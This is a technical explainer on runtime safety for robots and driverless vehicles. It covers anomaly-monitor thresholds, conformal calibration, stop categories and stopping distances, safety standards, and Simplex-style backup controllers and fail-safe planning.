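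Other checks follow objects over time. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that looks for abnormal sizes and positions, labels that keep changing, and objects that suddenly disappear. In Tempe, the Uber car's software changed its label for the pedestrian several times, so a monitor like this might have raised an alarm before the crash.

A monitor that checks detections against physical limits can also flag correct ones. If its speed limit for pedestrians is 3 metres a second, it would raise an alarm about someone standing on a scooter moving at 9 metres a second. The alarm would still be useful, because the planner may be relying on the same limit.

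Cross-checks fail when both sensors have the same problem. Dense fog weakens both camera and lidar, and still water can mislead both.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. Hodge and colleagues recommend that designers specify the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. A common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the test anomalies raise an alarm, then measure what share of ordinary inputs also raise one.

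Suppose the scores of ordinary and anomalous scenes both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalies score 3 points higher on average. A threshold that catches 95% of anomalies is 1.645 points below their average, which is 1.355 above the ordinary average. About 8.8% of ordinary scenes then trigger an alarm. Reducing this to 1% while still catching 95% of anomalies requires the averages to be about 4 points apart.

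Many papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and report how many unfamiliar ones the monitor also accepts. At that threshold, Hein and colleagues' first network would have accepted 78% of house-number images. Both measures depend on which anomalies the researchers test.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way of setting the threshold from ordinary runs alone. An engineer records n successful runs, notes the highest score in each and sorts these n values. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

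k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a target of 5%, k is 95. If the next run is like the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the scores do not follow a bell curve.

The procedure above needs enough runs to guarantee a low rate. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) had ten successful runs for each of their two tasks on real robots. With ten runs, the lowest rate the procedure can guarantee is one in eleven, or about 9%.

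The guarantee applies to whole runs, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) makes clear for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. If each run lasts ten minutes, a rate of 5% allows one run with a false alarm in every 200 minutes of operation. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the target. Römer and colleagues note that a guarantee about missed failures would require examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect.

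The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new runs together would make no statistical difference. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that robot data often breaks this assumption. Successive measurements are related, and changing surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors gradually make new runs differ from old ones. If engineers calibrate a delivery robot in summer, most of its runs in the first snow might raise alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that scores on successful runs stayed similar when robots moved to new tasks, which is encouraging but does not restore the guarantee.

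A company can test for such a shift by comparing recent scores with those from calibration. Hodge and colleagues include the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 95% of the calibration scores were below some value but only 70% of this week's are, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. With enough runs, this would be strong evidence of a change, even if no single score looked alarming.

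### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, and a monitor detects 95% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million scenes contain 100 anomalies, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

If each scene lasts a second, the robot gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds. It would stop 36 times an hour if every alarm triggered a stop, and needless stops can cause harm.

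The alarm still raises the probability of an anomaly 94-fold, from 0.01% to 0.94%. That may justify slowing down or running a more demanding check, even if it doesn't justify an emergency stop.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. In the bell-curve example, the averages would need to be about 5.4 points apart instead of 4. A better score could separate them that far, but designers can also make the alarm depend on more than one image.

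### Persistence and relevance

Requiring several high scores in a row can reduce false alarms. If errors were independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The monitor would then raise only one false alarm in the million scenes and still catch 86 of the 100 anomalies.

But successive images are not independent evidence, because they show almost the same puddles, shadows and glare. Suppose a false alarm on one image makes a false alarm on the next 90% likely. Three in a row then have a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, and about 8,100 of the 9,999 false alarms remain. Waiting mainly removes brief errors, such as a flash of reflected light. Images from another angle or data from another sensor can give the robot more information than extra images from the same spot.

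Römer and colleagues found that a monitor using a short window of recent scores worked better than one using only the current score or one adding up scores over the whole run. The monitor using only the current score flagged most successful runs as failures. The one adding up scores detected failures late, mainly because failed runs lasted longer.

Waiting for repeated high scores can also make a monitor miss a hazard. In one simulated drive in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a monitor needed three high scores in a row before it would intervene. The scores did not stay high for long enough, and the car hit a pedestrian.

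A monitor can also ignore anomalies that don't affect the robot's task, such as an odd sculpture behind a fence. If only one in 50 of the 9,999 false alarms concerns something that could enter the robot's path, about 200 remain. If all 95 real alarms concern the path, nearly a third of the remaining alarms are real. But the monitor has to predict where objects will go, and it may make the same mistake as the planner. In Tempe, a monitor that relied on the car's own predictions could have dismissed the pedestrian as irrelevant.

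### Detecting novelty and predicting failure

A novelty detector estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, while a failure predictor estimates whether the robot is about to fail. Their outputs often differ, because a robot can handle many unfamiliar scenes well and fail in ordinary ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports experiments on common image datasets in which the best novelty detector was not always the best at catching the network's errors.

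Römer and colleagues tested this difference on five tasks, three in simulation and two on real robots. They changed the size of blocks, the position of a chair or the twist in a rope, and the robot sometimes still succeeded. One existing novelty detector raised false alarms in 76% of the successful runs.

Their own monitor, FIPER, combines two scores. One measures novelty, using a small network trained to match the outputs of another network with fixed random settings. The match is close on familiar inputs and poor on new ones. The other score measures how scattered the robot's possible next actions are. Actions that cluster into two clear choices, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, score lower than actions spread over everything in between.

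FIPER predicts a failure only if both scores are high. On average, it caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. When one high score was enough, with the same type of threshold, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. The conformal guarantee does not cover that type of threshold. With a type that it does cover, requiring both scores to be high caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs.

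Other failure predictors learn from recorded failures. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor for driverless cars that estimates the risk of an imminent collision. The paper notes that a monitor trained on a fixed set of drives may be unreliable for behaviour that was rare in them, so it can share the weakness of the network it watches. EvoEye uses the current monitor to choose which new scenarios to collect for the next round of training.

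In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that detects robot-arm failures after they happen, such as a gripper missing or dropping something. They first trained it on 25 hours of recorded robot work without failure labels. They then used a much smaller set of labelled recordings, 52 in one version and 100 in another, to teach it the stages of four tasks and what failure and completion look like. In operation, it needs only the instruction and recent camera images.

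They tested it in 40 simulated trials of sorting tools and 40 real trials of packing reels. It detected 11 of 12 failures in simulation and 15 of 18 on the real robot. The simulated robot recovered from all 11, and the real one from 13 of its 15. No false alarm triggered a recovery in either test. Each check took about 180 to 200 milliseconds.

These results are promising, but the samples are small. With 18 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%, and with no false alarms in 40 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per trial. Both tasks were also in the labelled training data, so the trials do not show how well the monitor works on an unfamiliar task. A warning after the event is useful when an arm has dropped a reel, but when a car has hit someone, it comes too late to prevent the injury.

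### Effects on driving in simulation

A monitor can score well on recorded data and still make driving worse, because its alarms change what the car does next. For *AutoAgent0*, researchers from UCLA and three other American universities tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, using 80 ordinary routes and a copy of each with something unfamiliar added. The same trained network drove all 160 routes.

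The monitor in the pedestrian crash calculated its score from the network's 32 best candidate paths, and the score rose when the network rated those paths almost equally. The researchers had calibrated the alarm threshold on 40 other routes. The car slowed down when the alarm went off and stopped if it continued. The car succeeded on 63.8% of routes without the monitor but only 46.3% with it. On the unfamiliar routes, success fell from 52.5% to 32.5%.

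A route counted as a success only if the car finished it without a collision or certain other faults, so a car that stopped for good also failed. The comparison does not give separate collision figures, so it does not show that the monitor caused more crashes. The car also followed a request to slow down only if a separate scoring rule rated the new path above the old one, which limited what the monitor could do. In another simulated drive, a safe-distance rule triggered a request to brake as animals crossed the road, but the original plan had a higher rating and the car kept going.

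Checking the planned path directly gave better results. The researchers added a verifier that compares each path with objects found by a separate detector and rejects paths likely to end in a collision or leave the road. Over 200 routes, this cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. The success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often could only brake.

Cross-checking the camera against the lidar, with a vision-language model reviewing doubtful objects, cut collisions further to 0.050 per route and raised the success rate to 74.0%. Also letting the car reverse or drive around obstacles raised the success rate to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 per route. With perfect information about nearby objects from the simulator, the success rate was 90.3%, so perception errors still caused some of the failures.

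The simulator paused, typically for about four seconds, whenever the language model was choosing one of these manoeuvres. A real car would keep moving. According to *AutoAgent0*, it would need a separate low-level safety system that keeps running while the language model works. Hodge and colleagues' review includes AESOP, which pairs a fast detector with a slow language model, and FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to plan fallbacks.

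## How a machine is brought to a stop

When a heartbeat timer runs out or a monitor raises an alarm, the robot's motors and brakes still have to stop it. Builders of factory machines developed most of the methods for this, and the same terms and calculations apply to robots that drive around.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop by what happens to the motors' power. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts the power at once. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes this as an uncontrolled stop, because the motors no longer slow the machine or guide it. For example, if a warehouse robot's motor electronics fail, a switch might cut the power while mechanical brakes close on the wheels.

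In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered while they slow the machine down and lose power once it has stopped. A delivery robot does this when it brakes with its wheel motors, sets a parking brake and then switches the motors off.

In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the machine down and stay powered afterwards. An arm carrying a heavy part can halt when someone comes close, hold the part still and later continue from the same position. But a powered motor can start moving again if its electronics fail, so a separate controller has to check that the joints stay still and cut the power if one moves.

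Cutting the power at once may not be the safest choice, because it leaves the machine little control over how it stops. *Glossaries*, part of a manual for a robot arm, warns that the arm may leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. If the arm is reaching into another machine at the time, it could hit the frame even though its planned path was clear.

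A wheeled robot that brakes only with its motors will coast when they lose power. If it is moving at 1.5 m/s and rolling friction slows it at 0.15 m/s², it will roll another 7.5 metres. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts down. A car with electric steering may also be unable to follow a bend if it loses power.

Stopping a machine can be dangerous when it is holding up a load or its own weight. *ARC-2*, a 2026 proposal for controlling what robots may do, gives the example of a care robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Withdrawing the robot's permission to act during the move could cause harm. A two-legged robot falls over without power, as Ding, Cui and colleagues note in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

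### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, whereas a sensor triggers a protective stop, for example when someone interrupts a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening).

Emergency stops must override all other functions in every mode, according to the rules summarised in a manual from the motor maker JVL. They must also be category 0 or 1, so the motors always end up without power. Protective stops can leave the power on. On an arm described in Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, the emergency button triggers a category 1 stop and an external safety sensor triggers a category 2 stop.

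An emergency stop is only a backup. *Robot stopping functions*, from another arm's safety manual, forbids builders to use it in place of safeguards. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, also advises against relying mainly on such complementary measures when the initial risk is medium or higher. Someone has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it. If that takes 1.5 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels three metres before it starts to stop.

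The emergency stop button is even less useful on a street, where a pedestrian may not know that a delivery robot has one. Robots in public places therefore depend mainly on protective stops, which rely on the robots' sensors.

The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, also requires a safety function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, this function should stop the robot without making it drop its load and discourage people from using the emergency button as an off switch.

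### Calculating the stopping distance

A robot moving at speed v keeps that speed during the total delay t, which runs from the triggering event until the brakes take effect. It travels vt in that time. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed while braking is v/2. The braking distance is therefore v/2 times v/a, and the total is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

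Suppose a remotely driven vehicle loses its radio link at 15 metres a second. It has a timeout of 1.0 second, its brakes take another 0.5 seconds to act, and it slows at 4 m/s². The distance is

15 × 1.5 + 15² / (2 × 4) = 22.5 + 28.1 = 50.6 metres

At 30 metres a second it is

30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 4) = 45 + 112.5 = 157.5 metres

Doubling the speed from 15 to 30 metres a second roughly triples the stopping distance, because the distance travelled during the delay doubles and the braking distance quadruples. The delay's share of the total falls from 44% to 29%, so shortening the timeout reduces the total by a smaller proportion at the higher speed.

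If a wall is 40 metres ahead when the slower vehicle loses its link, the vehicle has 17.5 metres left to brake. It hits the wall at about 9 metres a second.

### Wet ground, slopes and loads

The tyres' grip limits the deceleration to μg on level ground, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.4, which is plausible for wet asphalt, the limit is 3.9 m/s² and the result hardly changes. On wet leaves or mud the coefficient might be 0.2, which halves the limit to about 2 m/s².

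On a downhill slope, gravity reduces the vehicle's deceleration by g sin θ, where θ is the slope's angle. For a 10% slope, the reduction is almost 1 m/s². The effect of a load depends on what limits the braking. If the brakes supply a fixed force, 50% more mass cuts the deceleration by a third. If the tyres are the limit, the extra weight also increases their grip, so the stopping distance stays about the same as long as the brakes are strong enough.

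The table gives the results at 15 metres a second, with the same delay of 1.5 seconds.

| Conditions | Deceleration (m/s²) | Braking distance (m) | Total distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level and dry | 4.0 | 28 | 51 |
| 10% downhill, dry | 3.0 | 37 | 60 |
| 50% more mass, same braking force | 2.7 | 42 | 65 |
| Level, very slippery | 2.0 | 56 | 79 |
| 10% downhill, very slippery | 1.0 | 110 | 132 |

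The slope alone adds 9 metres to the stopping distance and the slippery surface alone adds 28, but together they add 82. On a slippery slope steeper than about 21%, the vehicle would not stop.

A robot with a tall load can also tip forwards if it brakes too hard. Tipping starts at a deceleration of gb/h, where h is the height of the centre of mass and b is its horizontal distance behind the front wheels. If b is 0.3 metres and h is 0.9 metres, the limit is 3.3 m/s², even on ground with excellent grip.

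### From stopping distance to protective field

Many warehouse robots have a laser scanner that monitors a protective field, an area in front of the robot where any object triggers a stop. The field has to be at least as long as the stopping distance, plus a margin for measurement errors. The delay before braking doesn't include the radio timeout, because the scanner is on the robot.

A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², needs 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres to stop. This assumes that the person in front of it stands still. The robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second would cover another 2.1 metres in that time, so the field has to be 3.3 metres long.

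Ding and colleagues at Siemens made a similar calculation for a light curtain at the open side of a humanoid robot's workspace. The curtain, the controller and the wireless link took up to 0.12 seconds to deliver a stop command, and the robot then took up to a second to stand still. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed the standard prescribes, covers 1.8 metres in 1.12 seconds, so the curtain must be at least that far from the hazard. The standard adds an allowance for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. If the wireless message takes as long as the link's 192-millisecond watchdog allows, the distance grows by about 25 centimetres. The robot may also walk towards the curtain, so Ding and colleagues limited its speed and chose where it could go.

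If the available distance D is fixed, solving the same equation for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

A vehicle that has to stop within 40 metres, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², can drive at up to 12.9 metres a second. If rain or a downhill slope reduces the deceleration to 2 m/s², the limit falls to 10 metres a second. A robot therefore has to slow down as soon as it detects either condition, because by the time the alarm goes off it is too late to shorten the braking distance.

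### Why the stop path is simple

The distances above assume that the brakes respond. Engineers therefore keep the path from the stop signal to the brakes short and separate from the software that plans the robot's movements. The learned software can request a stop but should not be able to cancel one.

Such a path often uses two contactors, which are electrically operated switches, one after the other in the motors' power supply. If one welds shut, the other can still cut the power and stop the robot. The emergency button also has two sets of contacts, wired separately to a safety-rated controller. This computer continually tests itself and compares the two signals, and it stops the machine if they differ.

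As with two radio links, a common cause can disable both channels. In an example that Ding and colleagues cite, Siemens cautiously assumed that 10% of failures affect both channels. If each channel has a 1% chance of having failed when the robot needs to stop, both will have failed in about one case in 900, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if failures were independent.

Designers use a spring to press the brake shut and an electromagnet to hold it open as long as there is power. A cut cable or a flat battery then stops the robot instead of leaving it without brakes. This works well for a slow robot, but on a fast car a spring brake at full force could lock the wheels, and a car can't steer with locked front wheels.

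Fast vehicles therefore need reserve power for controlled braking and steering. This takes little energy. If the steering motor draws 500 watts, steering through the 5.25-second stop from 15 metres a second takes about 2,600 joules, roughly a twentieth of what a phone battery holds. Keeping the reserve supply independent of the main one is harder. It needs its own wiring and a switch that disconnects it from a short circuit in the main supply, and the vehicle has to test it regularly, since a dead reserve battery could otherwise go unnoticed until the main one fails. A vehicle that has to reach a safer place before it stops needs more energy.

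### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure of a stop function is a fault that would prevent the robot from stopping when it must. The limits below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The last column shows how often a fleet of 1,000 robots, each working ten hours a day, would have such a failure at the upper limit.

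| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in the fleet every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | day |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 days |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 days |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 days |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 days |

A fault in the stopping system can cause harm only if the robot needs to stop before anyone has found the fault. Designers choose how reliable the system must be based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are near it and whether they could get out of the way.

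The failure rate of the whole path is the sum of the rates of its parts. In the Siemens example, an emergency stop for a factory machine, the button and its checks contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller 5.0 and the two contactors 1.45. The total of about 7.4 is well below the limit for level e. Ding and colleagues could not calculate a total for their humanoid, because its balancing software takes the place of the contactors and nobody has established how often that software fails.

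A trained perception network has the same problem. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), notes that the standard has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Level e for the brakes therefore covers their response to a stop command, but not a network's failure to detect a pedestrian and send that command.

How strictly to require two channels is debated. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the earlier edition required both level d and an architecture in which no single fault disables the safety function. The new edition no longer requires that architecture if the failure rate is low enough, and KEBA's experts wonder whether single-channel designs will follow.

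### Current editions of the standards

The current text on stop categories is the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1, amended in 2021, as listed by IEC (2021). A draft of the next edition moved to a further stage in February 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *IEC 60204-1 ED7*.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. The third edition of its first part, published in February 2025, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops (ISO, 2025). *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the United States adopted the same material under the designation R15.06-2025. The current standard for driverless trucks in factories and warehouses is the second edition of ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023). The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/DIS 3691-4* lists a revised draft from April 2026.

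ISO 10218 covers only workplaces that exclude the public, so a robot on a pavement is outside its scope. ISO 13482 covers service robots, and ISO lists a final draft that will replace the 2014 edition.

### Starting again

Suppose a delivery robot loses its link and stops, and a child crouches in front of it to look at it. A few seconds later the link returns. If the robot drove off as soon as it received a heartbeat, it could hit the child, because the heartbeat shows only that the link works again, not what has happened around the robot in the meantime.

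Safety controllers latch a stop, meaning they keep it in force after its cause has gone. In the Siemens humanoid's workspace, someone must clear the light curtain or release the emergency button and then confirm the reset on a control panel. Techman Robot's manual requires the user to check for hazards before releasing the button. The reset should only permit motion, and a separate command should start it.

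DGUV explains that the controller has to detect a change in the reset button's signal, rather than just check whether the button is pressed. Otherwise a button that has jammed, or that a worker has taped down, would reset every stop immediately.

Some protective stops can end automatically. Techman Robot lets the user choose whether the robot resumes manually or automatically after certain external sensors stop it. Automatic resumption is reasonable for a warehouse robot that waits for someone to cross its path, as long as its scanner covers the whole area where the robot could hurt them. It is unsafe if a person can step through a light curtain and stand undetected on the other side.

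A remote restart needs care because the operator may not see someone beside a wheel. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to limit remote access so that it can't endanger people nobody has noticed in the hazard zone. After losing its link, the robot should also discard any commands sent before the stop, since they may still be queued. It can then check its brakes and sensors, wait until the link has been stable for several seconds and send the operator fresh video before it accepts a command to start.

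## Handing control to a backup that can always stop

A working brake is of little use if the stop command comes too late. A learned planner can leave a robot too little room to stop even when no part has failed, for example by following a lorry too closely. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will never do this, so engineers often pair the network with a simpler, verifiable controller that takes over while the robot still has room to stop.

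### A capable controller, a simple backup and a switch

The best-known arrangement of this kind is Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of its co-authors, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it as 20 years old. Simplex has a main controller, a backup and a switch. The main controller drives the robot towards its goal and may be a neural network that nobody can verify. The backup may only be able to brake in its lane, but engineers can prove that it works. The switch checks the main controller's commands before they take effect, and hands control to the backup if a command could lead to a situation the backup can't handle.

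The backup must be able to stop the robot, but it doesn't have to be able to finish the trip. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can move the robot only while the checks pass. A company can therefore install a new version of the learned controller without verifying the backup again, as long as the rest of the vehicle, including its brakes and weight, stays the same.

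Aircraft already use this pattern. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military jets from flying into the ground, the backup is one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The standards body ASTM publishes rules for such designs under the number F3269. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft, but the current one, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems generally. Under the current edition, a builder may use a complex function that does not meet the usual aerospace development rules if a run-time safeguard keeps its behaviour within safe bounds.

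The switch and the backup must both keep running to protect the robot. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash both. Running them on a separate computer with its own power supply helps, for the same reason that engineers keep the path to the brakes separate from the planning software.

### The switching condition

Switching to the backup requires an exact rule, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the terms needed to write one. A state lists everything that matters for the robot's motion, such as positions and speeds. A state is admissible if it violates no safety limit, and recoverable if it is admissible and the backup can keep the robot within its safety limits from then on. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second, one metre behind a lorry that is braking hard. The car's state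 is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable.

Let R be the set of recoverable states. Let Δ be the longest time the system may need to detect a problem, switch over and get the backup's commands to the brakes. Let F(x, Δ) be the set of all states the robot could pass through in that time, starting from its present state x, whatever the main controller does and whatever other road users do within assumed limits. The main controller may keep control only if

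F(x, Δ) ⊆ R

This means that every state the robot could reach during the delay must be one from which the backup can keep it safe. It isn't enough for x itself to be in R, because the robot may have left R by the time the backup takes effect.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 15 metres a second. The backup in the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is u, the rear car's state is recoverable if the gap g satisfies

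g ≥ v² / (2 × 4) − u² / (2 × 8)

The two terms are the cars' braking distances. Here the rear car is no slower than the front one and brakes more gently, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped. At 15 metres a second the distances are 28.1 and 14.1 metres, so a starting gap of about 14 metres is enough if the backup is already in control.

Now let Δ be half a second. In the worst case, the front car starts braking just as the main controller accelerates at 2 m/s². During the delay the rear car travels 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres a second, from which it needs another 32 metres to stop. The gap therefore has to be at least

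7.75 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres

The backup has to take over before the gap falls below 14 metres. If the switch tested only the current state, it would leave the main controller in charge at 20 metres, and in the worst case the car would then hit the one in front at nearly 7 metres a second.

Control eventually has to return to the main controller. If it returned at the same gap of 25.7 metres, small fluctuations in the gap could make control switch back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the backup in control for a minimum time, long enough to steady the robot. Another solution is to require a larger gap for the return, such as 30 metres.

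### A hardware test with injected faults

Calculating R and F requires a model of how the robot moves. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested how much an imperfect model matters. They used a wheeled robot designed for jobs such as delivering parcels along pavements, and counted any deviation of more than a metre from its path as a safety violation.

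Their backup was a standard path-following algorithm with two settings. The slower setting could recover from more positions, and the faster one usually got the robot back to its path sooner. For each setting, they calculated beforehand which sideways and heading errors the backup could recover from on bends of different sharpness. This took a laptop about 100 minutes per setting, but afterwards the robot only had to look up the results. Its checks took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

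To create a fault, they reversed the main controller's steering commands, first in a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation. The switch looked one cycle ahead, and in four sets of 1,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres.

They then injected faults into the real robot as it drove in circles, and varied the switch's lookahead. The table totals the results across all circles and backup settings.

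| Look-ahead (seconds) | Times the backup took over | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 |

Looking one cycle ahead was enough in all 4,000 simulated runs but failed in more than half of the cases on the real robot, which in one case ended up 11 metres from its path. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits, so the robot could reach states that the calculated F did not include. A longer look-ahead made up for this, but the team found the right length by trial rather than proof. All three violations at half a second happened when the backup could switch between its two settings while recovering. Even with no violations in 70 takeovers, the true violation rate could be as high as about 4%.

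Jäger and colleagues also tried a neural network as the main controller, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. In three runs on an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the backup took over about once per run for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often the switch would fail with such a network.

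### Planning a stop before every move

A fixed backup, such as braking hard in a straight line, is a poor choice on a bend or a level crossing. In fail-safe planning, the robot works out a new stop for each situation before it needs one.

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a planner that, in every cycle, computes the next piece of the trip and an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop. A separate program checks both. If both pass, the car drives the next piece and stores the emergency manoeuvre. If either fails, the car follows the last emergency manoeuvre that passed.

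Suppose a car drives at 10 metres a second and makes a new plan every half second. It travels 5 metres between plans and needs another 12.5 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the program has to confirm that the next 17.5 metres will stay clear. The first plan passes this check, and the car drives 5 metres. The next plan needs the road to be clear up to 22.5 metres from where the car started, but a pedestrian has appeared at the kerb and could step out at the 20-metre mark, so the new plan fails. The car brakes as it planned half a second earlier and stops at 17.5 metres, 2.5 metres before the point where the pedestrian could step out.

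If the car sets off with an approved stop, it always has one afterwards, because it either approves a new stop or carries out the old one. This remains true if the planner crashes or produces a dangerous plan, as long as the checking program, the stored manoeuvre and the brakes still work. Each approved stop also proves that the car is in a recoverable state, so nobody has to calculate the whole of R. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions a 2021 method by Pek and Althoff that finds such stops by convex optimisation, which computers can do quickly and reliably.

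The check must cover the whole time until the car stops, which is three seconds in the example. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second could reach any point within 4.8 metres. If the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, it needs 5.5 seconds to stop, and the radius grows to 8.8 metres. As *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes, predictions that reach further ahead cover larger areas, so more plans fail the check.

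If a plan fails the check, the planner in that paper gradually shifts the intended acceleration towards the emergency manoeuvre until the check passes, so the car may only have to slow down a little instead of stopping. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) describes a refinement in which the planner chooses the trip and the emergency manoeuvre in a single calculation. The car then slows down early for a blind corner, because approaching it fast would leave no valid way to stop.

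### What the car assumes about everyone else

These guarantees are only as reliable as the predictions behind them. In the example of one car following another, the required gap depends heavily on what the front car might do.

| Assumption about the front car | Gap needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| It keeps its speed | 0.4 |
| It brakes at up to 4 m/s² | 11.6 |
| It brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 25.7 |
| It may stop dead, for example by hitting a wall | 39.8 |

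*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) used the assumption in the top row, that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. Even if the calculation is correct, the rear car can still crash if the front car brakes.

Planners also cannot practically allow for everything that other people could physically do. On an ordinary two-lane road, any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line, so a car that had to be safe against this could hardly drive there. Planners therefore usually assume that others obey at least some traffic rules. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) gives a safety argument that holds if the car starts in a safe state and its predictions include everything that others might do. In practice, it limits those predictions by traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. *Contingency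 Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that when others break the rules, the emergency manoeuvre may itself provoke a collision. For example, a tailgating van might run into a car that stops hard.

The planner can allow for places it cannot see by assuming, for example, that a cyclist is about to come out from behind a parked lorry, and slowing down until its planned stop would be short enough. This does not protect against an object that is in view but that perception has missed, because the checking program works from a list of detected objects. If a pallet on the road is not on the list, a path through it passes the check, and the stored emergency stop may go through it as well. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* treats correct input data as an assumption that some other part of the system has to justify. A wrong position estimate has the same effect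 as a missed object, since the program would then be checking a path that the car is not on. Hodge and colleagues note that if the car has left its operational design domain, nobody can assume that any of the safety guarantees still hold.

One way to reduce the problem is to apply Simplex to perception. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues build on, the learned network does the driving while a conventional lidar program checks for obstacles the network has missed. It does not classify them. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

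y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall from 40 metres away, a distance for which the earlier braking example gave a top speed of 12.9 metres a second. For someone lying in the road, 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed distance is only 20 metres and the safe speed drops to 8 metres a second. An obstacle less than 10 centimetres tall has no guarantee at any distance.

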